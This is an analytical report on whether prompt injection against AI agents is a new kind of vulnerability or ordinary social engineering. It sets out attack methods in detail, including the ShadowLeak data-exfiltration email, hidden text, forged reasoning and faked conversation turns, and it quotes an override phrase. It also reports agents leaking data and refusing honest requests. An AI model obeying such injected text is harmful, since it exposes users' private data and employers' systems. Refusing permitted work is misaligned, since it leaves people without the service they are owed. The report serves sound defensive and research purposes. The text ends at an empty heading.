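# Social engineering of people and exploitation of AI agents: which vulnerability is new

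## The two kinds of attack, and four senses of "new"

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into doing or disclosing something that helps an attacker. It is much older than computers. It matters in computer security because people have access that attackers want. An attacker who can persuade a clerk to pay an invoice, or a help-desk worker to reset a password, doesn't need to break any software. Organisations now give similar access to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that can send mail, edit records or move money. Attackers can mislead these agents too. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction. Security specialists disagree about whether this is an old problem with a new kind of target or a different weakness altogether, partly because "new" can mean several things.

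### Deceiving a person

Official definitions of social engineering differ in breadth. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several under *social engineering*. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The definition from NIST's current digital identity guidelines also includes unauthorised access and fraud. The *social engineering* entry in the dictionary of SNIA, a storage-industry association, repeats the definition in an international standard, which covers manipulating people into performing actions as well as divulging confidential information. A definition needs this broader wording to cover payment fraud, because a clerk who is tricked into altering a supplier's record reveals nothing.

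Phishing is sending deceptive messages to obtain credentials, money or a click. One of NIST's definitions describes it as "a digital form of social engineering". Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one target. In pretexting, the attacker invents an identity or situation to make a request look legitimate, by email, by telephone or in person.

The most widely known account of how such an attack unfolds, in Kevin Mitnick's book *The Art of Deception*, divides it into four phases: research, building trust, exploiting trust and using the result. *Social Engineering Attack Framework*, by Mouton, Malan and colleagues, illustrates the phases with an attacker who wants to get onto a company's wireless network. He first learns that a particular help-desk attendant knows the network password, and collects personal details about that person. He then uses the details in conversation to pass himself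 off as an old school acquaintance. Once they are on friendly terms, he asks to use the company's wireless network to send an email, which sounds like a trivial request. The attendant gives him the password, and the attacker connects. This attack relies on the attendant liking the attacker, but others can rely on authority, an earlier commitment or a favour owed.

Mouton and colleagues dispute Mitnick's last phase. They argue that getting a password out of a person is social engineering, but that using the password to break in is a different kind of attack because it has no human element. The distinction is clear enough when the attacker obtains something, such as a password, to use afterward. It is less clear when the victim performs the harmful act, as when a clerk sends money to the wrong account. The request and the use of the access are then a single event, and the attacker never holds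 any access. An attack on an AI agent typically takes this form, because the agent already has the tools to perform the harmful act.

### How an agent reads and acts

A language model continues a text one small piece (a token) at a time. An AI agent wraps that model in ordinary software. In the loop described by NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (2025), the software prompts the model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function with inputs the model specified), and includes the result in the next prompt.

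That prompt combines text from several authors. The developer writes standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user adds a request. Software then fetches outside content that may be relevant, such as documents, web pages or emails. In NIST's example, the developer tells a financial assistant to be concise, a user asks about a company's results, and the software supplies two documents. The model receives all of this, together with the earlier turns of the conversation, as one text.

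In an invented example, an accounts clerk receives an email, apparently from a supplier. The writer falsely claims that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has already agreed to the change, and gives a new account number. If the clerk updates the record, the next payment goes to the attacker.

Now suppose the company hands the same inbox to an agent. The developer's instructions tell the model to keep supplier records up to date, and an employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail. The agent's software fetches the email and adds its text to the model's input, alongside the instructions and the request. The model then writes a tool call, a short structured text that names the function for editing supplier records and supplies the new account number. The software carries it out. The attacker only wrote some of the text on which the model's output depended,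 and never touched the company's systems. Software can label the different parts of the input, but David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data.

*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reports a rule of thumb from researchers at Meta, which lists three properties of an agent that are dangerous in combination: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside world. The accounts agent and the clerk both have all three.

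### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection comes in a direct and an indirect form, and the difference lies in who the attacker is. *AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, sets it out in symbols, which a slightly simpler notation can convey. Write the agent as a function A that turns the developer's instructions S, the user's request U and the outside content C into a tool call T:

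T = A(S, U, C)

The attacker can alter only the input that reaches the agent, not A, S or the tools. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and adds malicious text d to the request. No outside content is involved, so the agent computes A(S, U + d, ∅). In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker plants d in outside content that the agent will later read, so the agent computes A(S, U, C + d).

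David C's example of the indirect form is a recruitment system that scores CVs. An applicant with no access to the system hides an instruction in the CV to approve the candidate, and the model follows it. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's own user.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, objected that people keep using that term when they mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. Prompt injection targets an application, and is possible only when that application combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. NIST instead groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injection together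 as "direct prompting attacks", partly because the same techniques work for both. Willison's distinction is more useful for a comparison with deceived employees, because the sender of the supplier email is trying to use the company's access, while a user who coaxes a chatbot into writing something forbidden isn't using anyone else's.

The attacker's email can contain only the false story, in the same words that went to the clerk, or it can include text that would never work on a clerk, such as a command to the model hidden where no human reader sees it. NIST lists this kind of hiding among the known techniques.

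Researchers disagree about whether the plain false story counts as prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think it should, and they reject the common description of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The problem is that the approval may not exist, rather than that the email contains an instruction.

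To test how much the difference matters, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of emails to an office assistant, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In one pair, about a draft supplier agreement, the first email said that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's prompt injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, then had to pick out the emails that claimed authority. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because the detectors had only the email, which can't show what the user has really authorised. Still, the results indicate that a filter for injected commands offers little protection against a pretext.

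In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) proposes a separate name, synthetic social engineering, for deceptive communication that exploits an AI agent's responses to social cues such as authority or obligation. The term overlaps with prompt injection but does not replace it. For example, a message that falsely reports the user's approval and tells the agent to proceed fits both terms. In the narrower usage, "prompt injection" refers only to text that a model treats as an instruction, and "pretext" refers to the false story, though one email may contain both.

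Some evidence suggests that an agent's resistance to social engineering is a poor guide to its resistance to prompt injection. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared agents under social engineering alone with the same agents when the attacker added prompt injection. On one measure of vulnerability, GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% to 68.8%, while Opus-4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the injected text made it more cautious. The paper concludes that the two defences are "orthogonal" dimensions of capability. That seems too strong, because the comparison added injection to social engineering and most of the models got worse. However, most models lost less money when injection was added, because the injected text cut short the longer story the attacker had been using to raise the stakes.

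### The confused deputy

A deceived clerk and a misled agent both use their own access for the benefit of someone who lacks it. Computer security has long called a program in that position a "confused deputy", and writers with different opinions about AI agents all rely on the idea. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that a machine can execute, and could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it a licence to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records.

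One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence, found it valid, and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could not be barred from writing in other people's directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. A check for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code had been correct until the staff added the licence. Hardy thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission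 to write to it. If users had to give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, this user could not have directed it to the billing file, because he had no capability for that file.

A confused deputy is a component that an outsider induces to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. Nobody lied to the compiler, and it could not have been more suspicious because it had no judgement. The clerk has judgement and can ask a colleague whether the story about the finance director is true. An AI agent resembles both in part. Like the clerk, it can follow a story and weigh whether it is plausible, but it also acts on text that no clerk would regard as addressed to anyone.

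*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading a web page, classifies these agents as confused deputies but notes a difference from the classic case. With Hardy's compiler, the ambiguity is about which principal, or master, the deputy serves, whereas with an agent it is about what the principal intended, because the agent cannot reliably distinguish a user's request to open a page from instructions on the page. Hardy's capabilities tie each permission to the party who supplied it, which is harder when the user's request and the attacker's text arrive as prose in a single input.

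### Four ways to be new

The claim that AI agents bring a new vulnerability can be about the attack's mechanism, the authority it exposes, its scale and cost, or the remedy it needs. These four categories are this report's own and are not standard in the field.

A vulnerability is new in mechanism when the attack works in a way that was not possible before. If the accounts agent changes the bank details because the email tells a plausible story, the mechanism is the same one that fooled the clerk. If it changes them because of a command in invisible text, the mechanism is new, because the clerk would have seen only a blank space. The natural test is to give people and agents the same message and compare the results. Equal results would not prove that the same process occurs in both, and Boots studies agents' responses to authority without assuming that they feel anything like deference.

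Even when the trick is old, the authority it exposes can be new. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can affect it, including the people in it. If an agent takes over the clerk's job with exactly the clerk's permissions, the company's attack surface stays much the same. It grows if the agent can also read the whole company's mail, or if it can edit records at a point where outsiders previously dealt only with a web form.

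Boots separates three questions that such exchanges tend to raise together: who is writing, what evidence supports the claim, and whether anyone has permitted the action. If an attacker broke into the supplier's real mailbox and sent the supplier email from there, it would pass a check on the sender's identity, but it could still give a false account number and request a change that nobody at the company has approved.

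Scale and cost concern how many attempts an attacker can afford and how often they work. Researchers measure how often they work by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a study's stated rules. A low rate protects targets less when attempts are cheap, because the attacker can make more of them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 1%, 300 emails give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success.

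The sum applies to both clerks and agents, and AI can lower the cost of writing to either. But attempts on agents may be far from independent. A story that fools one clerk may well fail with the next, while a story that fools one company's agent may also fool agents at other companies that run the same model. NIST notes that some attacks also transfer from one model to another.

A vulnerability can also be new in the sense that existing protections do not deal with it. Companies already defend against the false supplier email with out-of-band verification, which means checking a request through a separate channel that the requester does not control. The clerk, for example, telephones the supplier on a number from the company's own files. Two other protections limit the damage when a deception succeeds. Least privilege means giving a person or a program only the access that the task requires,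 so that whoever reads supplier mail cannot also release payments. A deterministic control is a fixed rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as the limit on refunds in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). All three protections can apply to the accounts agent without change. If they are enough, the remedy is old even where the mechanism is new. The vulnerability is new in this sense if the company also needs a model that reliably ignores commands in its mail, something it never had to require of a clerk.

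The debate over AI agents includes three views of what has changed. The first is that misleading an AI agent is ordinary social engineering with a new kind of target. OpenAI leans this way when it compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom outsiders will sometimes deceive, and whose powers the employer therefore limits. The second is that language models have a flaw that people lack. David C takes this view when he calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". The third is that AI matters mainly because it makes deceiving people cheaper, so it is a greater threat to the clerk than to the agent.

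A person can hold more than one of these views, because they do not all concern the same sense of "new". Someone might believe that invisible commands exploit a flaw peculiar to models, that payment limits and call-backs designed for staff will contain most of the damage, and that criminals will still take more money from clerks than from agents for years to come. OpenAI and David C describe the cause of the problem differently, but both want to limit what an agent can do without relying on the model's judgement.

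## The case that misleading an AI agent is ordinary social engineering

OpenAI's post of 11 March 2026 makes the fullest case for treating a misled agent like a deceived employee. *Understanding prompt injections*, the company's guide for users, also calls prompt injection "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI likened prompt injection to online scams and said it would probably never be fully solved.

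The March post also argues from the way attacks have changed. Early injections were bare commands, such as an instruction added to a Wikipedia article for any AI model that read it. Models often obeyed because their training had not exposed them to hostile text. Newer models obey such commands less often, so attackers now deceive them as a swindler would deceive an office worker, with a plausible business reason, a claim that somebody has authorised the action, and a task that looks routine. OpenAI concludes that companies should protect agents as they protect staff, by assuming that some deceptions will succeed and limiting the harm that follows.

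The argument is most persuasive when it rests on the work the agent does. Anyone who acts for an employer on information from strangers will sometimes act on a lie, because checking everything would take too long and ignoring strangers would make the job impossible. Training may stop an agent from obeying commands in Wikipedia articles, but an agent that handles mail will still depend on what other people tell it, as a clerk does.

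### What the email does to its reader

OpenAI illustrates the change with an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The same email appears in *ShadowLeak*, an account by the network security company Radware of an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a report. The user had connected the feature to a Gmail account and asked it to research the day's emails about the process for new employees. The attacker wanted Deep Research to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and send them to a server the attacker controlled.

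The email opens with a friendly greeting and mentions a meeting the week before, at which the reader supposedly raised the subject. This makes a stranger sound like a colleague and the request sound like the reader's own idea. A short list of tasks follows. Two are dull and harmless, which makes the one that matters, finding the employee's details, look routine. The email then tells any AI assistant that may be processing it that the assistant has full authorisation, which answers a question a careful reader would ask. The destination for the data has the name of a compliance system, so sending private information to an outside server looks like following a rule. Radware's full version adds a deadline and a warning that the report will be deficient if the last step is missing.

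Most of this could work on a human assistant, except the passage addressed to software. Radware notes that an attacker can also hide the instructions from the employee by using tiny or white lettering. This is still consistent with OpenAI's argument, because the lettering hides the text only from the employee, while the agent reads every word. Someone who defrauds a clerk by telephone would also want to keep the call from the finance director.

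OpenAI reports that the email worked 50% of the time in testing with that one user request. It doesn't give the number of trials, and the figure is not a success rate for prompt injection in general. Radware's shorter advisory also reports success about half the time, but for a simple instruction and a plain web address. The success rate rose considerably when the researchers added urgency and an official-looking destination. They report that their final version worked every time in repeated tests, before OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025.

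Radware's account of how its researchers developed the email is more informative than any of these percentages. A direct instruction to send the data failed, as OpenAI's argument implies it would. So did a thin pretext that the user had asked for the transfer. The researchers still came to regard convincing the model that the task was legitimate as "relatively easy". It was harder to get past other restrictions, which stopped the agent from opening a suspicious address or sending raw personal data even when it accepted the story. The researchers did this partly by technical means.

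### Which attacks work now

One company's example can't establish that attacks in general have moved from commands to stories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

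The competition gives some support to the claim that newer models are harder to fool. When the organisers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because the collection included attacks that had already worked on the older one. Newer models are still vulnerable. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, an automated judge classified 19.6% of attacked runs as ending with the agent compromised.

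The results give less support to the claim that successful attacks now resemble social engineering. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, at 4.3%, was to plant forged reasoning steps in the text, written as if they were the model's own. This would not work on a person, who would not mistake a stranger's note for their own thoughts. Telling the agent to stop thinking critically (4.1%) and offering rewards or threatening punishments (4.0%) were almost as successful, and the organisers describe both as classic social engineering. That description fits only loosely, since one of their examples threatened the model with the loss of 30 tokens. The three rates are also too close to rank with confidence, because some participants used a favourite strategy repeatedly. Among attacks that the organisers re-ran on other models, the most successful strategies,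 at around 30%, all imitated the format of the agent's own system, for example by faking earlier turns of the conversation.

A defender of OpenAI's view could reply that the contest gave participants little chance to build a convincing story. They had a single message, whereas confidence tricks often take days. They also knew the exact action they had to trigger, which favours technical methods.

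Evidence from the open web doesn't settle the matter. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that Google's researchers found more malicious injections on public websites than before but judged them unsophisticated. By contrast, SoftwareSeni's *IPI in the Wild* reports that *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, put social engineering at 85.2% of the attack texts it observed. But that category includes claims of authority alongside role-play and invented personas for the model, and those last two would rarely work on people. OpenAI's claim is also about the most effective attacks, and a count of planted texts doesn't show which of them worked.

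### The customer-service worker

OpenAI mainly compares an AI agent that reads outsiders' messages to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer who wants refunds to go out for the right reasons, but a customer might falsely claim that an earlier refund never arrived, or threaten harm if none is given. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to get round them, so separate software caps the refunds and flags suspicious emails.

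The comparison with social engineering explains why OpenAI has little confidence in filters that screen an agent's incoming messages for malicious ones. Once an attacker writes a believable business email, detecting it is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context, such as whether last week's meeting took place. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recorded near-chance scores for two such filters, which fits this reasoning.

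OpenAI makes this point about filters. It applies less strongly to the agent, which may be able to compare the email with the rest of the inbox and the user's request. A company also doesn't always need to detect the lie. The ShadowLeak email asked the agent to send an employee's home address to an unfamiliar server, and a rule can block that whether or not the email's story is true. OpenAI's link check, Safe Url, works this way.

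The security specialists Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan use a similar example of a worker to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an IEEE Spectrum essay that the Berkman Klein Center lists under January 2026, they imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the employee to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No employee would comply. Schneier and Raghavan argue that people have instincts about risk, remember who has proved trustworthy, and have workplace procedures for awkward cases. People also have what the essay calls an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and ask the boss when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan judge current models "far more gullible than people".

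Some of Schneier and Raghavan's evidence supports OpenAI's position, however. They say models fall for tricks such as flattery, appeals to groupthink and false urgency, which are standard social engineering. They also recall a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search employees. On this evidence alone, agents would differ from staff only in how easily they are fooled. Their deeper objection is that a model receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel. They do not know whether anyone can make such a model immune to injection, and they say science has yet to establish how much of the problem is inherent and how much comes from training.

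### Whether the cause is the same

OpenAI argues from the similarity of the attacks on people and agents to similar safeguards. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), an academic paper on attacks against web agents, goes further and claims that agents "inherit the same cognitive blind spots" that social engineers exploit in people. Similar safeguards are poor evidence of a shared weakness, because one safeguard can limit the harm from several causes. A bank's transfer limit caps the loss whether a clerk was deceived, took a bribe or made a typing error. People who regard prompt injection as a technical flaw give much the same advice as OpenAI. In SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, one researcher, Harang, tells developers to restrict access and to design systems on the assumption that the model is vulnerable.

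Similar failures between people and agents are better evidence, but they can mislead too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents and 22 people on the same 16 "dark patterns", website designs that manipulate users. Both groups did badly on pre-ticked consent boxes, confusingly worded questions and buried information, and both resisted shaming and false urgency.

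People and agents seemed to fail for different reasons. People skimmed the page or followed their usual habits on websites. Some agents noted the ticked box in their written reasoning but left it ticked because unticking it was not part of the task. When a site added an extra item to the shopping cart, 70% of the people dealt with it, while an agent running Claude 3.7 noted the duplicate and went on to the checkout. The study was small, the models are now old, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its behaviour. Still, the study shows people and agents failing at the same point without an obvious common cause.

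The best reply is that OpenAI's argument does not require people and agents to fail for the same reason. A company limiting the refunds its agent may issue has to know that the agent will sometimes be wrong, but the reason makes little difference to the limit. The reason matters much more for predicting whether better models will fail less often. They should if agents fail because their judgement is poor, but better judgement may not be enough if agents can't reliably tell whose instructions they are reading.

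### What OpenAI has to gain

OpenAI sells agents, and it benefits if customers see prompt injection as a familiar business risk. A company that already tolerates occasional refund fraud may tolerate similar failures in software, but it may hesitate to connect its mail to a product with a defect that nobody can repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* raised this objection to OpenAI's earlier post, from December 2025. It called the comparison with scams misleading because scams exploit human inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models. It also accused OpenAI of shifting responsibility to users, or at least of suggesting that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

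The charge about responsibility fits the March post poorly, because the post tells developers to limit what an agent can do. It is stronger against OpenAI's guide for users, which advises them to review each confirmation carefully and avoid broad instructions. The commercial motive is a reason to check the argument, but several of OpenAI's statements run against its interest, including its admissions that agents will sometimes be misled and that filters usually miss well-developed attacks. Radware, which sells protection for agents and so has reason to make the threat sound serious, also describes its attack as social engineering for machines.

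More seriously, the March post gives no figures comparing how often agents and human workers are deceived. Schneier wrote in August 2025, in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks. A supporter of OpenAI's view can answer that no workforce is secure against social engineering either. That is reassuring only if agents are deceived about as rarely as staff and the resulting losses are about as small.

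### A model that resists better than a person

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says using one will not always be feasible or cost-effective. Its expectation assumes that resistance increases with intelligence. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to injection (r = −0.31 between score and attack success, not statistically significant), though thirteen models are too few to rule out a stronger one. Within the Claude family, more capable models were more resistant, but across companies a model's family and training seemed to matter more than its general ability.

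Intelligence also can't supply missing facts, such as whether a manager gave the approval that an email claims. The agent has to verify those through a separate channel. The benchmark *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools for checking, such as a way to call a relative the attacker had mentioned. In the Chinese-language tasks, 11 models verified an average of about 14.5% of the points they could have checked. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often, at 31.6%, but attackers still succeeded in 75% of its tasks. GPT-6 had the lowest attack success rate, 16.9%, even though it checked only 13.8% of the time. He and colleagues attribute its low rate to general caution.

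A worker who refuses everyone can't be deceived, but is no use to the employer. When He and colleagues gave the agents honest requests from real contacts, GPT-5.4, which had the second-lowest attack success rate, refused 45% of them. To be better than a person at the job, a model would have to resist liars while still serving honest customers.

Direct comparisons so far suggest that AI agents can resist at least one kind of manipulation about as well as people do. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns (manipulative page designs) they met on websites, and the best agent avoided 68.3%. But dark patterns are a milder test than a liar with a prepared story.

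An attacker can also practise on a model in a way that is impossible with a clerk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent. It tries an injection in a simulator, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the text and tries again. Criminals will usually see less than OpenAI does, but Radware's researchers, who were also outsiders, used what they could see of the model's reasoning to improve their email. A model that resists a new story better than a person does could still be fooled by one that the attacker has already refined on an identical copy.

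## The case that language models have a flaw people do not

OpenAI compares an agent with a customer-service worker based on the work they both do. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C makes the opposing case, based on how they read. He argues that a language model has no built-in way to treat one piece of text as an instruction and another as only information. If he is right, a model could become very good at detecting lies and still sometimes follow instructions that nobody with authority wrote.

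### A job application read by a database and by a model

The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL, which uses quotation marks to show where a piece of data begins and ends. Suppose a company's recruitment site stores applicants' surnames, and a careless programmer has written it so that it pastes whatever they type into the middle of an SQL command. An applicant who types a quotation mark followed by a command can end the surname early, and the database runs the rest as if the company's own program had written it. An attacker can copy or alter a whole database this way.

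A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the database a command with an empty slot for the surname. The database parses the command before putting the surname in the slot, so it treats anything in the slot as text, even if an attacker has entered a command there.

Nothing similar protects David C's CV-scoring system from an applicant who hides an instruction in his CV. The developer would like to fix "score this CV against our requirements" as the only instruction before the CV arrives, but the model has no slot to put the CV in. Software joins the developer's text and the CV into one sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₜ, and the model computes

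p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

which is the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. Every token in the CV is part of what the prediction depends on. David C's summary is that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

A database can keep commands and data apart because SQL has a grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural language has no equivalent grammar for a parser to use. The recruitment model also has to judge the CV, so the CV must affect its output, whereas a surname makes no difference to what the database does with it. The developer wants the candidate's qualifications to influence the score, but not a sentence addressed to the model, and both are just words in the CV.

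This is why David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities would have fixed Hardy's compiler, but he argues that nobody can fix a model in an equivalent way. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and a model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate that risk. Although "inherently" suggests a permanent flaw, he writes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

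### What role markers and training change

Developers' software inserts markers into the sequence to show where the system prompt, the user's request, the model's own reasoning and any outside content begin and end. Developers then train the model to give most weight to the system prompt and least to outside content. But the markers are more tokens for the model to take into account, and training changes how likely the model is to follow them, so neither measure works like the database's slot. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that attackers can still trick models trained on these markers.

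Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how the markers affect models' internal activity. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to identify which markers surrounded a passage from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

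Next they applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers in place, it rated the model's reasoning passages 85% likely to be reasoning. With all the markers removed, the rating was 83%. When the researchers marked the entire conversation as the user's words, the rating was again 85%, and the same passages were rated only 2% likely to be user text. The ratings depended almost entirely on how the text sounded. The classifier also helped to predict which attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where it detected the least confusion about roles to 70% where it detected the most. Ye and colleagues worked with models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may separate roles better.

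Training has made injection harder. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an attacker who adapted to the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. These figures don't support their claim that the chance that the model fails climbs toward certainty. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The reported 63.0% suggests that attacks on some tasks failed however often the attacker tried.

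Newer models have done even better. Willison reports a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the company commissioned in July 2026. With a safety feature called auto mode switched on, none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against the company's newest models. He also describes a public challenge in which people tried 6,000 times to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and failed every time.

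These results are strong evidence against the idea that a missing boundary makes every model easy to fool, but they do not offer the guarantee that a parameterised query does. A programmer who uses such a query knows without testing that no surname will run as a command, whereas a developer who uses a model can only count failures among the texts that somebody has tried. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that when separation is only probable, an attacker can use an optimisation program to search for cases where it fails.

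Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the missing boundary into a theorem. They imagine an ideal detector that examines the model's internal representation of some text and guesses whether the source was trusted or untrusted. If both are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they follow the same distribution, so any overlap leaves some error. Overlap is certain at the model's input, because the model starts from the same list of numbers for the word "should" whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the representations also overlap deeper in the model, where a word's representation also reflects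 the text around it. Their theorem rules out only perfect protection, and it doesn't apply where software outside the model decides which actions to allow.

Their definition of a secure model may be more useful than the theorem, because it separates the flaw peculiar to models from ordinary deception. A secure model's decisions about refusing requests or using tools can depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how the attacker has encoded it. A model that met this standard could still change the supplier's bank details, because the false story about the finance director is part of the email's meaning.

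### The same flaw in older machines

Bruce Schneier thinks this kind of flaw is old. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, posted on his blog Schneier on Security in May 2024, he compares language models with the American telephone network of the 1960s, whose switches took commands as tones on the same line that carried people's voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and a hacker named John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced it. AT&T changed its tones, made them more complicated and tried to keep them secret, but callers could still send commands because voices and commands shared a channel. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, fixed this by carrying commands separately from speech, so tones played into a phone no longer controlled the switches.

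Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's security software, makes a similar argument under the heading "Nothing New Under the Sun" in *AI Injection Attacks*, a post on his blog text/plain. His precedent is the Von Neumann architecture, the usual computer design, in which programs and data share one memory. An attacker can supply more data than a program has made room for, so that the excess spills over and the processor runs it as code. The alternative Harvard architecture keeps code and data apart. About 20 years ago, processors gained a feature that marks areas of memory as data so that the machine won't run what is in them. Lawrence says he doesn't know enough about language models to tell whether one could follow the Harvard design.

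Both precedents support the view that the confusion is old, but they give less reason to expect a quick remedy. Schneier argues that engineers can't split a model's input as they split the telephone network, because a model is useful only if what it reads can change what it does. A telephone switch never had to interpret the conversation. Code and data are distinct in memory, yet Pant and colleagues count roughly three decades of successive defences before engineers had meaningfully contained the problem there. Narisetty and colleagues observe that related database and web attacks declined because engineers changed the structure of the systems, not because filters got better at recognising malicious text. They list the fix for prompt injection as "open".

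David C agrees that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but he calls the comparison dangerous because it may mislead developers. Web developers learn that a standard technique prevents SQL injection, and he has noticed that many security professionals assume prompt injection is conceptually similar. They may then look for an equivalent technique, or buy a product that claims to "stop" injection, and give the model powerful tools, believing it is safe.

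He also fears that as companies add models to most of their applications, they will face a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, but with no complete fix to end it. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to change how people built websites.

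Schneier and David C therefore disagree less than their comparisons suggest. Both place prompt injection among older attacks that turn data into instructions, and both think the fixes for those attacks don't work on it. They differ mainly about the long run, since Schneier wrote in 2024 that he expects some researcher will one day separate a model's data from its commands. If they are right on the points they share, prompt injection works like earlier attacks, but the lack of a fix is new.

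### What a clerk has that a model lacks

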